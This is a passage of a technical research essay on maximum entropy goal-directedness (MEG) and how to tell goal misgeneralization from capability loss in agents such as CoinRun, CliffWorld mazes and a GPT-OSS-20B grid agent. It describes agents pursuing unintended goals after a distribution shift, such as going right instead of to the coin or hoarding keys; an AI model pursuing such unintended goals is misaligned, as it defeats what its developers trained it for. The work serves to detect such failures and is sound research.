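Suppose an observer tests two agents, one of which follows the coin, in one environment where the coin is always on the right and another where it is always on the left. If the observer picks the best position goal separately for each environment, the coin-follower appears to want the right in the first and the left in the second, with a score of 0.37 each time. The observer can tell that it wants the coin only by requiring one goal to fit both environments.

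The observer also has to decide whether to use one β for both environments or fit a separate one in each. The next table shows average scores for the agent that goes right 90% of the time and the one that goes to the coin 90% of the time.

| How the observer combines the environments | Right-goer, "coin" | Right-goer, "right" | Coin-follower, "coin" | Coin-follower, "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
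| Separate β, unsigned | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Separate β, signed | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| One β for both | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

With separate, unsigned scores, the observer can't tell which goal an agent has, because the right-goer seems to seek the coin in one environment and avoid it in the other, and both count as evidence that the coin is its goal. Separate signed scores and a single β for both environments each identify both goals correctly, but they give different results when an agent is more skilful in one environment than in the other. An agent that gets the coin every time in one and 60% of the time in the other averages 0.36 nats with separate signed scores, but only 0.19 with a single β. Separate signed scores are better here because they show where the agent has lost skill.

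The requirement of a single goal has a loophole if the target variables include which environment the agent is in, because "be on the right in the first environment and on the left in the second" is then a single utility function. The requirement works only if the observer excludes such goals or penalizes their length, as the compression accounts do.

### Which environments to include

The score depends on how much weight each environment gets. The right-goer's score for the coin is still 0.08 if the coin is on the left in a quarter of the levels, 0 if it is on the left in half of them, and −0.37 if it is always on the left. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the shifts that matter as ones where the two goals require the same behaviour in nearly all training levels but conflict in most deployment levels. An observer who averages over too many levels where the goals agree will find that the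 intended goal still explains the behaviour quite well.

Choosing the environments is itself a research problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can watch the agent in only a few environments from a limited set. The inferred reward function has to be consistent with everything the agent did, so the experimenter should pick the environments that rule out the most reward functions. In the coin example, another level with the coin on the right would rule out neither goal, but one with the coin on the left can be enough to decide between them. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues' bounds on what an agent will do after a shift get tighter when the observer has seen the agent in several environments.

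But identifying an agent's goal is a different task from checking whether the agent is still competent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that experiments of this kind can identify a goal only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments, which rules out capability failures from the start. Averaging over many shifts may also hide a breakdown under one of them. In the coloured-spheres experiment, for example, the agent got stuck under one of the two shifts, and an average over both could have hidden this. It therefore makes sense to use varied environments to find candidate goals, and then to score the agent separately after the shift in question.

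Arghal and colleagues told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in a grid that it saw as text. Then they reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest path, so a drop in performance could not have come from a harder task. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures. They did not compute MEG, but an observer who used changes like these would not have to correct MEG for difficulty.

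Other grids contained a key that served no purpose. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grids without the key. The reflected and rotated grids could not have revealed this attraction, because they contained nothing but the goal for the model to go after.

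## Which alternative goal does a high score pick out?

A high score after a shift shows that some goal predicts the agent's behaviour well, but other goals may predict it just as well. An observer who allows every possible utility function will find a perfect fit for any agent that behaves consistently, even a broken one.

### A goal for every policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that any deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in the same situation, maximizes some reward function. Their function gives 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. This works equally well for an expert player, a network that jumps on the spot, and a fixed table of randomly chosen actions.

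MEG gives these goals the highest possible score. Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, with cheese on a random side of each. After a shift, a mouse makes the same arbitrary series of left and right turns on every run, wherever the cheese is. Only one policy is optimal for the goal of making exactly those turns, so the mouse scores 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats. A mouse that found the cheese at every junction would get the same score for wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. For this reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

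### Ways to exclude trivial goals

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the observer define utility over outcomes but not the agent's actions. This rules out "turn left at the first junction" as a goal. But each turn leads to a different square, so a utility function over squares can reward the ones the mouse enters, and the mouse still scores 6.9. The restriction helps only if the outcomes contain less information than the actions. If the observer counts only the pieces of cheese, the mouse gets five on average, the same as it would by moving at random, so it scores zero.

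Compression accounts instead penalise a goal for the length of its description. A goal that names a direction at each of ten junctions takes 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, to describe, which is exactly what it saves in describing one run. The observer has to describe the goal only once, so over ten identical runs the same 6.9-nat description saves 69 nats. Even then, the goal would have no advantage over a direct rule that lists the ten turns, because the rule is just as short.

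This remedy works only if the observer has already decided how agents turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call that step the planner, and show that if the observer may also choose the planner, any reward function can explain any policy. For example, one planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy in question. They argue that degenerate explanations like this are among the shortest, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these contain little else. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in an explanation also gives another of about the same length, with the opposite goal. The unsigned version of MEG has the same ambiguity between opposite goals, because it treats seeking and avoiding alike.

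An observer can also write down the goal before seeing how the agent behaves after the shift. This rules out goals tailored to a single level, such as staying in front of one particular crate.

The alternative goal should be one that training could have rewarded, so the training data is a natural place to look for candidates. *CoinRun* describes a proprietary algorithm that does this. It compared images of rewarded and unrewarded situations from training levels, where the coin was always on the right, with images from the new levels, which came without reward information. It produced two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The developers used these to train a better agent, but an observer could use them to test an existing one. The two goals would not have been tailored to that agent's behaviour, because the algorithm did not use any data from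 the agent.

### Goals fitted after the shift

Even a broken agent can look purposeful if the observer picks its goal using the same runs that are supposed to support it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why methods for inferring goals do not prevent this. An agent that values everything equally may behave in any way, including the way an agent with a definite goal would. The paper therefore requires an algorithm to find the right reward function only for agents that have preferences, and allows it to return anything for agents that have none.

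Chance alone can produce a good fit. Suppose an agent makes ten two-way choices at random, and each goal the observer considers favours one option at each choice. A given goal has a 5.5% chance of matching at least eight of the ten choices. If the observer tries 100 unrelated goals, the chance that at least one matches eight or more is over 99%. (This calculation is not from the literature.) A goal that matches eight would have an estimated MEG of 0.19 nats per choice, the same as the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. In ten new choices it would match about five, and the evidence would usually disappear. A penalty for the information needed to specify the goal would also expose the accident here, because specifying one goal out of 100 takes 4.6 nats and the eight matches save only 1.9.

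New runs in the same maze are enough to catch an agent that moves at random, but not one that fails in the same way every time. The mouse with the fixed series of turns would repeat them in every run, and the fitted goal would look better each time. To catch this mouse, the observer has to change the maze. A goal of ten particular squares predicts nothing in a maze with a different layout, and the observer would have to fit another goal to the mouse's next series of turns.

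If an observer tests only goals written down in advance, the right one may not be among them. A compromise is to divide the levels after the shift into two groups, search for a goal that fits the agent's behavior in one group, and score the agent for that goal in the other. The search can then be as broad as the observer likes, because a goal that fits the first group by accident will probably score poorly in the second.

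### "Go right" and "go to the wall"

Even when an agent pursues a goal perfectly, its behaviour may not reveal which goal it is pursuing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* gives two reasons for this. One is representational unidentifiability, which means that some changes to a reward function make no difference to behaviour in any environment. For example, multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes neither the behaviour nor the MEG. A constant reward function fits any behaviour, but its MEG is always zero.

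Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those where the observer has watched the agent. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less, and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one new layout the agent's route shows that it values y, and in another it goes to y because x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four.

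Simulations in the same paper show that inference from a single environment can produce large errors. The agent moved through 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the inference used only one maze, even the best of the many versions tested gave at least one square a value that was off by more than 5.

CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues note that the agent might be moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. *CoinRun* includes a picture of a trained agent stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it, which also fits both goals.

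A small example shows how MEG would score them. An agent starts in an open row, three squares left of a wall, and makes three moves, each left or right. "Go right" gives the same utility for each square gained to the right, while "go to the wall" gives 1 if the agent is at the wall after the third move and 0 otherwise. The table shows the scores in nats, which again are not from the literature.

| Behaviour | "Go right" | "Go to the wall" |
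|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Moves right 90% of the time | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Moves right 90% of the time until its first mistake, then at random | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The perfect agent gets the maximum score for both goals, so no number of runs in this row would separate the goals. The imperfect agents differ slightly because of what they do after a mistake. One step to the left puts the wall out of reach, so an agent that cares only about the wall has no reason to keep moving right. The difference is so small that the second agent would need more than 20 runs before the record favoured "go right" by 20 to 1. Changing the environment is much quicker. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right.

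Observing an agent in more environments reliably identifies its goal only if the agent acts optimally, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that more environments may not help if the agent errs systematically, because the observer can always attribute odd behaviour to either an odd goal or a mistake.

### Narrower and broader goals

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem, which they call granularity. A tennis player who wins in under an hour may have wanted simply to win, or to win in under an hour. An observer can add a condition to any goal, and if the agent's behaviour met that condition anyway, the narrower goal fits at least as well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure.

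In CliffWorld, a narrower goal scored higher than the true one. When the goal region was two squares long, an optimal policy scored 21.4 nats for the reward function it was optimal for, while the search over utility functions found others that scored 32.1 on average. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route more precisely. On a typical run, a gap of 10.7 nats makes the false goal look about 44,000 times as likely as the true one.

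However, the conclusion that nothing objective remains seems too strong. An experimenter could block the nearest goal square and see whether the agent goes to the other one. The two goals imply different behavior in that test, so the result would fit only one of them. The example does show that the highest score in a single environment is not enough to choose between goals.

### Means that look like ends

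MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate states, which they call the theorem of pseudo-terminal goals, shows that a high score may also belong to a means. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Let D be the agent's decisions, T the final outcome and S some variables in between. The theorem requires that S screen off T from D, so that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from knowing the decisions. It then states that

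MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where each side is the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves.

The proof turns any utility function U_T over final outcomes into one over intermediate states:

U_S(s) = Σₜ P(t | s) × U_T(t)

Under the screening condition, P(t | s) is the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same average utility under U_S as under U_T, and the two utility functions produce the same forecasts. So goals about S can produce every forecast that goals about T can, and possibly better ones.

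The means can score strictly higher. Suppose a mouse chooses one of three doors, with a 90% chance of food behind door A, 90% behind door B and 10% behind door C. It always chooses A. If the observer assumes that it wants food, the best forecast divides the probability equally between A and B, and the mouse scores ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats. If the observer assumes that it wants to go through door A, the mouse scores ln 3, or 1.10. Yet it may want only the food and have got into the habit of using door A. (A mouse's own actions, together with the situations in which it takes them, screen off everything that happens later, so the trivial goals are the extreme case of this effect.)

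In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the agent's final position screens off the coin. The theorem then guarantees that even an agent whose only goal is the coin will score at least as high for position as for the coin in training. When the coin's location varies, position no longer determines whether the agent gets it, and the agent can score higher for the coin.

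Langosco and colleagues trained one agent that came to treat a means as an end. The agent needed keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

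A high score for a means to a goal can also make a capability failure look like goal misgeneralization. Suppose a shift changes the chests so that an agent can still collect keys but no longer knows how to open a chest. Its score for chests falls and its score for keys stays high. The agent would seem to pursue keys competently, but its goal may still be to open chests, which it has lost the skill to do. An observer could test this by adding surplus keys and checking whether the agent goes out of its way to collect them.

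### When nobody has proposed the right variable

The opposite error is to give a low score to an agent whose goal nobody thought to measure. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. If the observer treats each maze as a choice between two objects, the agent scores about 0.35 nats per choice for wanting the yellow one. But an observer who considered only goals about fixed positions in the maze would get a score near zero, because the objects were in different places each time, and might conclude that the agent could no longer navigate competently.

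MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides. A lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness, so a low score counts against the goals on the observer's list but does not establish a capability failure. The observer would also need direct signs of lost skill, such as the agent dying at obstacles it used to clear.

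Adding more variables makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but also brings back the trivial goals. MacDermott and colleagues hope that work on the internals of neural networks will show which variables matter to an agent, and they plan to try utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Arghal and colleagues also turned to internal representations, because they think the assumptions needed to identify a goal from behaviour are unlikely to hold for language model agents. But the hidden states in a network's last layers largely determine its next action, so a utility function over them could reward the agent for whatever it does.

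### Does the test have to name the goal?

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not require the observer to choose one goal, because the agent mixture adds up the probabilities for all of them. They also say that showing a plausible alternative goal exists is enough for their purposes. This is reasonable because the runner needs the same jumps and the same timing whether its goal is to move right or to reach the wall, so an observer can recognise its skill without knowing which goal it has. A tie even helps the agent mixture. If two equally weighted goals fit the record equally well, the description is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, shorter than if only one of them did.

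The argument for naming the goal is that a claim about an unnamed goal can't be proven wrong. Some goal fits every deterministic policy unless the observer restricts the candidate goals. Without a definite goal, the observer also can't make predictions for new levels, compare scores before and after the shift, or check that the goal differs from the intended one. The goal matters to developers in practice too, because an agent that stops at walls and one that keeps going will behave differently the first time there is a gap in the wall.

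Answering most of these objections requires a definite prediction, not a single goal. "Go right" and "go to the wall" both predict that the agent will clear the obstacles, pass the coin and reach the far end of any ordinary level. An observer can write that prediction down before the test, and it will be wrong if the agent dies, gets stuck or turns back for the coin. So a test of retained competence can use a group of goals, as long as they all predict the same behaviour on the test levels and the intended goal is not among them. The observer needs to find out which of these goals the agent has only to predict its behaviour under a further shift, where the goals predict different behaviour.

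## Does a high score show competence?

If an observer finds an alternative goal that predicts what an agent does after a shift, a high MEG for that goal is strong evidence that the agent isn't acting at random. But MEG doesn't measure how well the agent pursues the goal. It can be low for an agent that pursues an easy goal perfectly and high for one that usually fails at a hard goal.

### Perfect agents with low scores

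MacDermott and colleagues found low scores for perfect agents when they made the goal in CliffWorld larger. They extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four along the top row and the back column, took an optimal policy for each version, and scored it for the reward function that it was optimal for. They also ran the search for an unknown utility function on each policy. The scores are in nats:

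| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG the search found (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Each of these four policies is optimal in its own version of the game, so the lower scores don't reflect less skill. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a reward function, doing well on it is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to. The score does rise from 16.8 to 18.9 with the fourth square, and this isn't noise, because the calculation for a known reward has no random element. So the number of goal squares is only a rough guide to how easy the goal is.

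The search scores stay between 32 and 36 because the search can find the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares, and few policies do well at that goal.

The effect is easier to calculate in a maze. (The figures for the mazes in this section are not from the literature.) A mouse passes ten junctions with two exits each and ends up in one of 1,024 dead ends. Some of them hold cheese, and the mouse can smell which. Every move has a certain result, and the mouse either gets cheese or doesn't. Its MEG for cheese then depends on only two numbers, the share p of runs in which it succeeds and the share p₀ in which a randomly moving mouse would:

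MEG = p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

The best forecast gives the successful routes a total probability of p, divided equally among them. A blind guess gives them a total of p₀, so the forecast makes each successful route p/p₀ times as probable as the guess does, and each failing route (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) times as probable. The formula averages the logarithms of these factors over the routes the mouse took in its runs.

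For a mouse that always succeeds, the formula reduces to −ln p₀. The score is 6.93 nats if one dead end holds cheese, 6.24 if two do, and 0.69 if 512 do. Doubling the number of successful routes lowers the score by ln 2, even though the mouse still always succeeds.

If every dead end holds cheese, the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example, in which a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If both directions lead to the same utility, the mouse's MEG is also zero, because reaching the black hole is no evidence that it wanted to get there.

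### A high score for an agent that usually fails

In mazes of this kind, a mouse that looks for cheese in 512 of the 1,024 dead ends, and always finds it, scores 0.69 nats. A second mouse looks for cheese that lies in a single dead end. It finds the cheese in only 30% of runs but scores 1.47 nats, about twice as high. It would need to succeed only about one time in six to match the first mouse's score.

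This ranking makes sense as a measure of evidence. A mouse that moved at random would find the single piece of cheese about once in 1,000 runs, so chance cannot plausibly explain a success rate of 30%. In the easier maze, a randomly moving mouse would find cheese in half its runs, so each success is weak evidence. But an observer who used the scores to decide which mouse was better at reaching its goal would choose the wrong one.

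Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures like MEG conflate being directed at a goal with having the capacity to reach it, and they want a measure that separates the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* similarly criticizes such measures for equating goal-directedness with task performance. This criticism is fair for a single goal in a single environment, where a higher return always means a higher MEG among agents that do better than chance. But MEG doesn't track performance across different goals or environments, because it also depends on how hard the goal is.

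A distribution shift can change that difficulty. If someone removed all but one of the 512 pieces of cheese, and the first mouse's success rate fell from 100% to 30%, its MEG would rise from 0.69 to 1.47. The task would be much harder, so we couldn't safely conclude from the higher MEG that the mouse had become more competent, or from the lower success rate alone that it had lost most of its skill.

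Measures of accuracy have the opposite bias from MEG here. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model chose optimal actions less often in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles. Its actions also became more random and differed more from those of an optimal policy. A shift to larger levels could therefore lower an agent's accuracy even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Agents that reliably miss the goal

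Unsigned MEG treats reaching a goal and avoiding it alike. The signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention corrects this by multiplying the score by the sign of a difference:

signed MEG = sign(average utility of the policy − average utility of random play) × MEG

If half the dead ends hold cheese, a mouse that always reaches cheese still scores 0.69 nats, and one that never reaches it scores −0.69. MacDermott and colleagues left the correction out of their own experiments for simplicity.

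The two unsigned scores are equal only because cheese is as hard to avoid as to find in this maze. If 1,023 of the 1,024 dead ends held cheese, a mouse that always found some would have an unsigned score for wanting cheese of 0.001 nats. A mouse that always ended up in the one empty dead end would score 6.93 nats, about 7,000 times higher, despite never getting cheese.

That mouse is skilful, since it has to make ten correct turns to reach the empty dead end. The unsigned score correctly shows that its failure is no accident, but is misleading about which goal it is pursuing. The signed score of −6.93 shows both that the failure is no accident and that the mouse is acting against the intended goal. In a test for goal misgeneralization, a large negative score for the intended goal is therefore both a sign of competence and a warning.

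An agent can have a negative score and still succeed nearly every time if the goal is very easy, because the sign shows whether the agent does better or worse than random play. In the same maze, a mouse that gets the cheese in 95% of runs has a signed score of −0.15, because a randomly moving mouse would get it in 99.9%.

### Longer levels and the upper bound

MEG adds up over decisions, so it can rise even as the agent becomes less skilled if a shift makes the levels longer. Suppose each junction now has its own piece of cheese on one side. In training, the mouse passes ten junctions and chooses correctly at 90% of them. After the shift, it passes 20 junctions and chooses correctly at 80%. Its error rate doubles, but its MEG rises slightly, from 3.68 nats to 3.85.

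An obvious way to put the two scores on a common scale is to divide each by the upper bound on MEG, which is the sum of ln k over all decisions, where k is the number of options at each decision. For two-way junctions, the bound is 6.93 nats in the shorter maze and 13.86 in the longer one. The mouse then scores 53% before the shift and 28% after it, which again shows the loss of skill. A mouse that still chose correctly 90% of the time would score 53% in both mazes.

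Dividing by the bound doesn't correct for difficulty, because the bound depends only on the number of decisions and options. The less successful mouse still scores higher after the division: the one that finds the single piece of cheese in 30% of runs gets 21%, while the one that always finds one of the 512 pieces gets 10%. In CliffWorld, if all four versions last equally long, they have the same bound, so the policy with three goal squares still scores only 44% as high as the policy with one.

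The bound also counts decisions that have no effect on the goal. If the mouse had to pass ten more junctions after finding or missing the cheese, the bound would double but its best possible score would stay at 6.93 nats. Even a perfect mouse would then reach only 50% of the bound. In CoinRun, the number of decisions also depends on the agent. An agent that gets stuck uses all 1,000 time steps, so its bound is ten times that of an agent that finishes the same level in 100 steps.

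Dividing by an optimal policy's score instead, as in the one-step version of CoinRun, avoids most of these problems. All four CliffWorld policies then get 100%, as does every perfect mouse except the one in the maze with cheese everywhere, where both scores are zero and the ratio is undefined. The mouse that succeeds in 30% of runs gets 21%. But for any one goal and environment, this ratio ranks agents that do better than chance in the same order as their return does, so return is simpler if the observer only wants to measure how well the agent does.

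### Other tests of competence

The next table shows the results of several tests on the two mice. One mouse always finds the easy cheese, and the other finds the hard cheese in 30% of runs.

| Test | Easy goal, reached every time | Hard goal, reached in 30% of runs | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0.69 nats | 1.47 nats | How strongly does the behaviour favour this goal over random play? |
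| MEG divided by the upper bound | 10% | 21% | How much of the evidence that these decisions could provide is there? |
| Return, scaled between random and best | 1 | 0.30 | How much of the possible improvement on random play does the agent achieve? |
| Exact optimality (*CoinRun*) | Passes | Fails | Could any policy do better? |
| Good performance without tuning (Shah and colleagues) | Passes | Probably fails | Does the agent do this task well now? |
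| Good performance after a little tuning (Shah and colleagues) | Passes | Depends on the mouse | Could the agent soon do this task well? |

Scaled return is

(V(π) − V(random)) / (V(best) − V(random))

where V is the average return on the alternative goal. Unlike the capability-adjusted score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, this formula compares the agent with the best of all policies, so it measures competence at the goal. It ranks the two mice the right way round.

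The score depends heavily on which policy is set as zero. The developers tested an ordinary *CoinRun* agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The developers suggest that the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. If the simple policy is set as zero and the best possible result as 100%, the trained agent's scaled return for the coin is only 8%. If random play were set as zero instead and got the coin in, say, 5% of levels, the same agent would get 57%. The simple policy is therefore the better zero for judging whether the agent seeks the coin, but the resulting score leaves out most of the skill needed to run right.

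Scaled return is also a poor measure of competence when the goal is trivial. Suppose a CoinRun agent gets stuck near the start, and an observer proposes that its goal is to stay in the left half of the level. The agent always achieves this, so its scaled return is 1. But if an agent that pressed buttons at random would also stay there in 95% of runs, the stuck agent's MEG for this goal is at most about 0.05 nats. The low MEG shows that the perfect return is weak evidence of competence.

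It also suggests a way to make precise the condition that Shah and colleagues left vague, that the agent should do nearly as well as possible at some "non-trivial" task. An observer could count a task as non-trivial only if an optimal policy for it has high MEG, and then use scaled return to judge the agent. This would exclude the goal of staying in the left half, but not a contrived goal such as making one particular series of turns, which is hard to achieve by chance and fits the agent's behavior perfectly.

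A low value on a scale like this can also come from skilful restraint. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more of them are left standing. They measured its "affinity" for trees on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 1 is greedy chopping. As the agent got better at chopping, it at first usually destroyed the whole forest. It eventually learned to chop sustainably, and its affinity was then close to zero when six or fewer trees remained and rose sharply at seven. An observer who tested the agent only when few trees remained, and only for the goal of chopping as fast as possible, could mistake this restraint for a return to random behaviour.

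### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines competence over a whole set of goals. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n describe its competence, where depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. One example is a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Its competence depends on how often it succeeds by either route, compared with a robot that always makes the best choice.

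For a single goal, the first mouse has a failure rate of 0 and the second 0.7. This definition does not subtract the success rate of random play, so a mouse moving randomly would have a failure rate of only 0.5 in the easy maze and look more competent than the second mouse. Requiring success at every goal up to some depth solves much of this problem, because random play rarely completes a long series of precise sub-goals.

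Richens and colleagues then prove that an observer can work out how the environment behaves from such an agent's policy alone. If an action leads to a certain next state with probability P, the error in the observer's estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5, the limit on the error is 0.71 for an agent that always matches the best possible agent, but only on goals of depth 2. This limit is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 0.5 anyway. The limit is 0.13 for an agent that achieves only 30% of the best possible success rate, but does so on all goals up to depth 101. So mediocre success at hard goals guarantees more about what an agent has learned than perfect success at easy ones, much as in the example of the two mice.

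An agent's competence includes its knowledge of its environment, which a shift can make out of date. But this test needs an agent that accepts new goals. A CoinRun network has no goal input, so an observer can only see how well the network does at the goals it pursues.

### Exact optimality and tuning

The mouse that finds the hard cheese in 30% of runs fails the test of exact optimality in *CoinRun*, and on a strict reading, one that finds it in 99% fails too. The definition uses an "approximately equal" sign but doesn't specify how large a difference is allowed. Some allowance is necessary even for the agent in the same paper, which the developers describe as going right, because in one level it stays on the left near some monsters and never gets past them. Setting the allowance means deciding how many such mistakes a competent agent may make, which the definition was supposed to settle.

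Shah and colleagues consider an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the task well without further training, and consider the agent capable of the task if it performs well after a little tuning. The second mouse probably fails the behaviour test. It would pass the capability test if a few more trials raised its success rate from 30% to 95%, while an untrained mouse would need thousands. If it needed as many trials as the untrained mouse, its present skill would be of little use for the task.

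The tuning test can reveal skills that an agent has but doesn't use, which neither MEG nor return can do. This matters because Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended goal. The test is less informative about easy goals, since an untrained agent would learn those quickly too. Tuning also changes the agent, so the observer has to show that it brought out an existing skill rather than teaching a new one.

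A more direct check, which needs no tuning, would be to test an agent's skills one at a time before and after a shift. The examples from Shah and colleagues suggest which skills to test, because they list each agent's capabilities separately from its goal. In the game with apples and monsters, the capabilities are collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters, so an observer could count how often the agent runs into a monster. In the world of coloured spheres, they are moving around and imitating another agent. A CoinRun agent that clears as many saws and chasms as before has kept those skills, whether it is heading for the coin, the wall or just to the right.

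## What happens to the scores when the agent makes mistakes?

An agent that still chooses well most of the time can have a MEG close to zero. The forecasts behind MEG assume that an agent errs less often where errors cost more. A trained network may err in other ways, and then both the score and the goal it points to can be misleading. (The worked examples below are not from the literature.)

### Random errors in CliffWorld

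MacDermott and colleagues scored nine ε-greedy policies in CliffWorld, each taking a different share ε of its steps at random. The scores are in nats, and the first row repeats the values for the optimal policy.

| ε | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG the search found (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
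| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

At ε = 0.1, the agent takes a best action on at least 90% of its steps, but its score for the true reward is 6% of the optimal policy's. At ε = 0.6 and above, the score is practically zero.

The first row comes from a separate experiment with goal regions of different sizes. Both experiments use CliffWorld, but MacDermott and colleagues don't state how many steps a run lasts in either experiment, and they give the other settings only in their code. Part of the fall from 37.8 to 2.4 could therefore come from a difference in set-up. Comparing the two scores within a row is safer, because both describe the same policy.

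The paper calls the fall in the known-reward score predictable because the policy becomes less optimal, and it attributes the fall in the search score to the policy becoming more random. At ε = 0.1, the score for the true reward falls by 94%, and randomness can account for only a small part of that drop. Suppose that one of four moves is best at each step and that a random step can also land on it. The agent then takes the best move 92.5% of the time. A forecaster who knew the agent's exact move probabilities would beat a uniform guess by 1.04 nats per step, compared with 1.39 for an agent that never errs. Randomness alone should therefore lower the score by about a quarter. The search score does fall by about that much, from 34.3 to 26.1, which also suggests that the two experiments used runs of similar length.

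An agent that makes mistakes is still easy to predict, but the true reward predicts its actions poorly. On a typical run, the utility function that the search finds looks about 20 billion times as likely as the reward that the agent's best actions maximize. An agent that played perfectly in training but started making mistakes after a distribution shift could have a low score for the intended goal and a high score for some other goal. This is the pattern expected of goal misgeneralization, but the agent would still be heading for the same square.

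The small rise at ε = 0.9, like the one for the fourth goal square, isn't sampling noise. The algorithm may have stopped slightly too early. Or an agent that tries to pass a cliff but makes mistakes most of the time may earn less than one that moves at random, and the unsigned score also counts doing worse than random as evidence of goal-directedness.

### One β for cheap and costly errors

The scores probably fall steeply because a single β has to describe every decision, and an ε-greedy agent is just as likely to act randomly near the cliff as elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this explanation.

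Suppose an agent faces two kinds of choice equally often, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action costs 1 unit of utility on safe ground and 10 next to a cliff. The agent errs 10% of the time in both places, so it loses 0.55 units per choice on average. The best soft-optimal forecast has to lose the same amount:

½ × [ 1/(1 + e^β) + 10/(1 + e^(10β)) ] = 0.55

The solution is β ≈ 0.26. With this value, the observer predicts that the agent will err in 7% of its choices near the cliff, which is close to the truth, and in 43% of its choices on safe ground, which is far too many. The score is 0.36 nats per choice near the cliff but only 0.10 on safe ground, an average of 0.23. If the observer fitted a separate β to each kind of choice, the values would be 0.22 near the cliff and 2.20 on safe ground, and the average score would be 0.37.

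The score falls much further when dangerous choices are rare. If only one choice in ten is next to a cliff and an error there carries a penalty of 100, the agent that errs 10% of the time scores 0.045 nats per choice. An agent that never errs scores 0.69, because an infinite β predicts even its least important choices. The first score is about 7% of the second, close to the 6% in CliffWorld. The match is a coincidence, since the penalties are invented, but the example shows that the wrong model of errors can produce a fall of that size.

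CliffWorld adds a complication because each step affects the next. As in the two-room example, a forecast with a low β allows for later mistakes, so it predicts that the agent will keep well away from the cliff. But an ε-greedy agent aims for the route that would be best if it made no mistakes.

### A forecast that assumes ε-greedy errors

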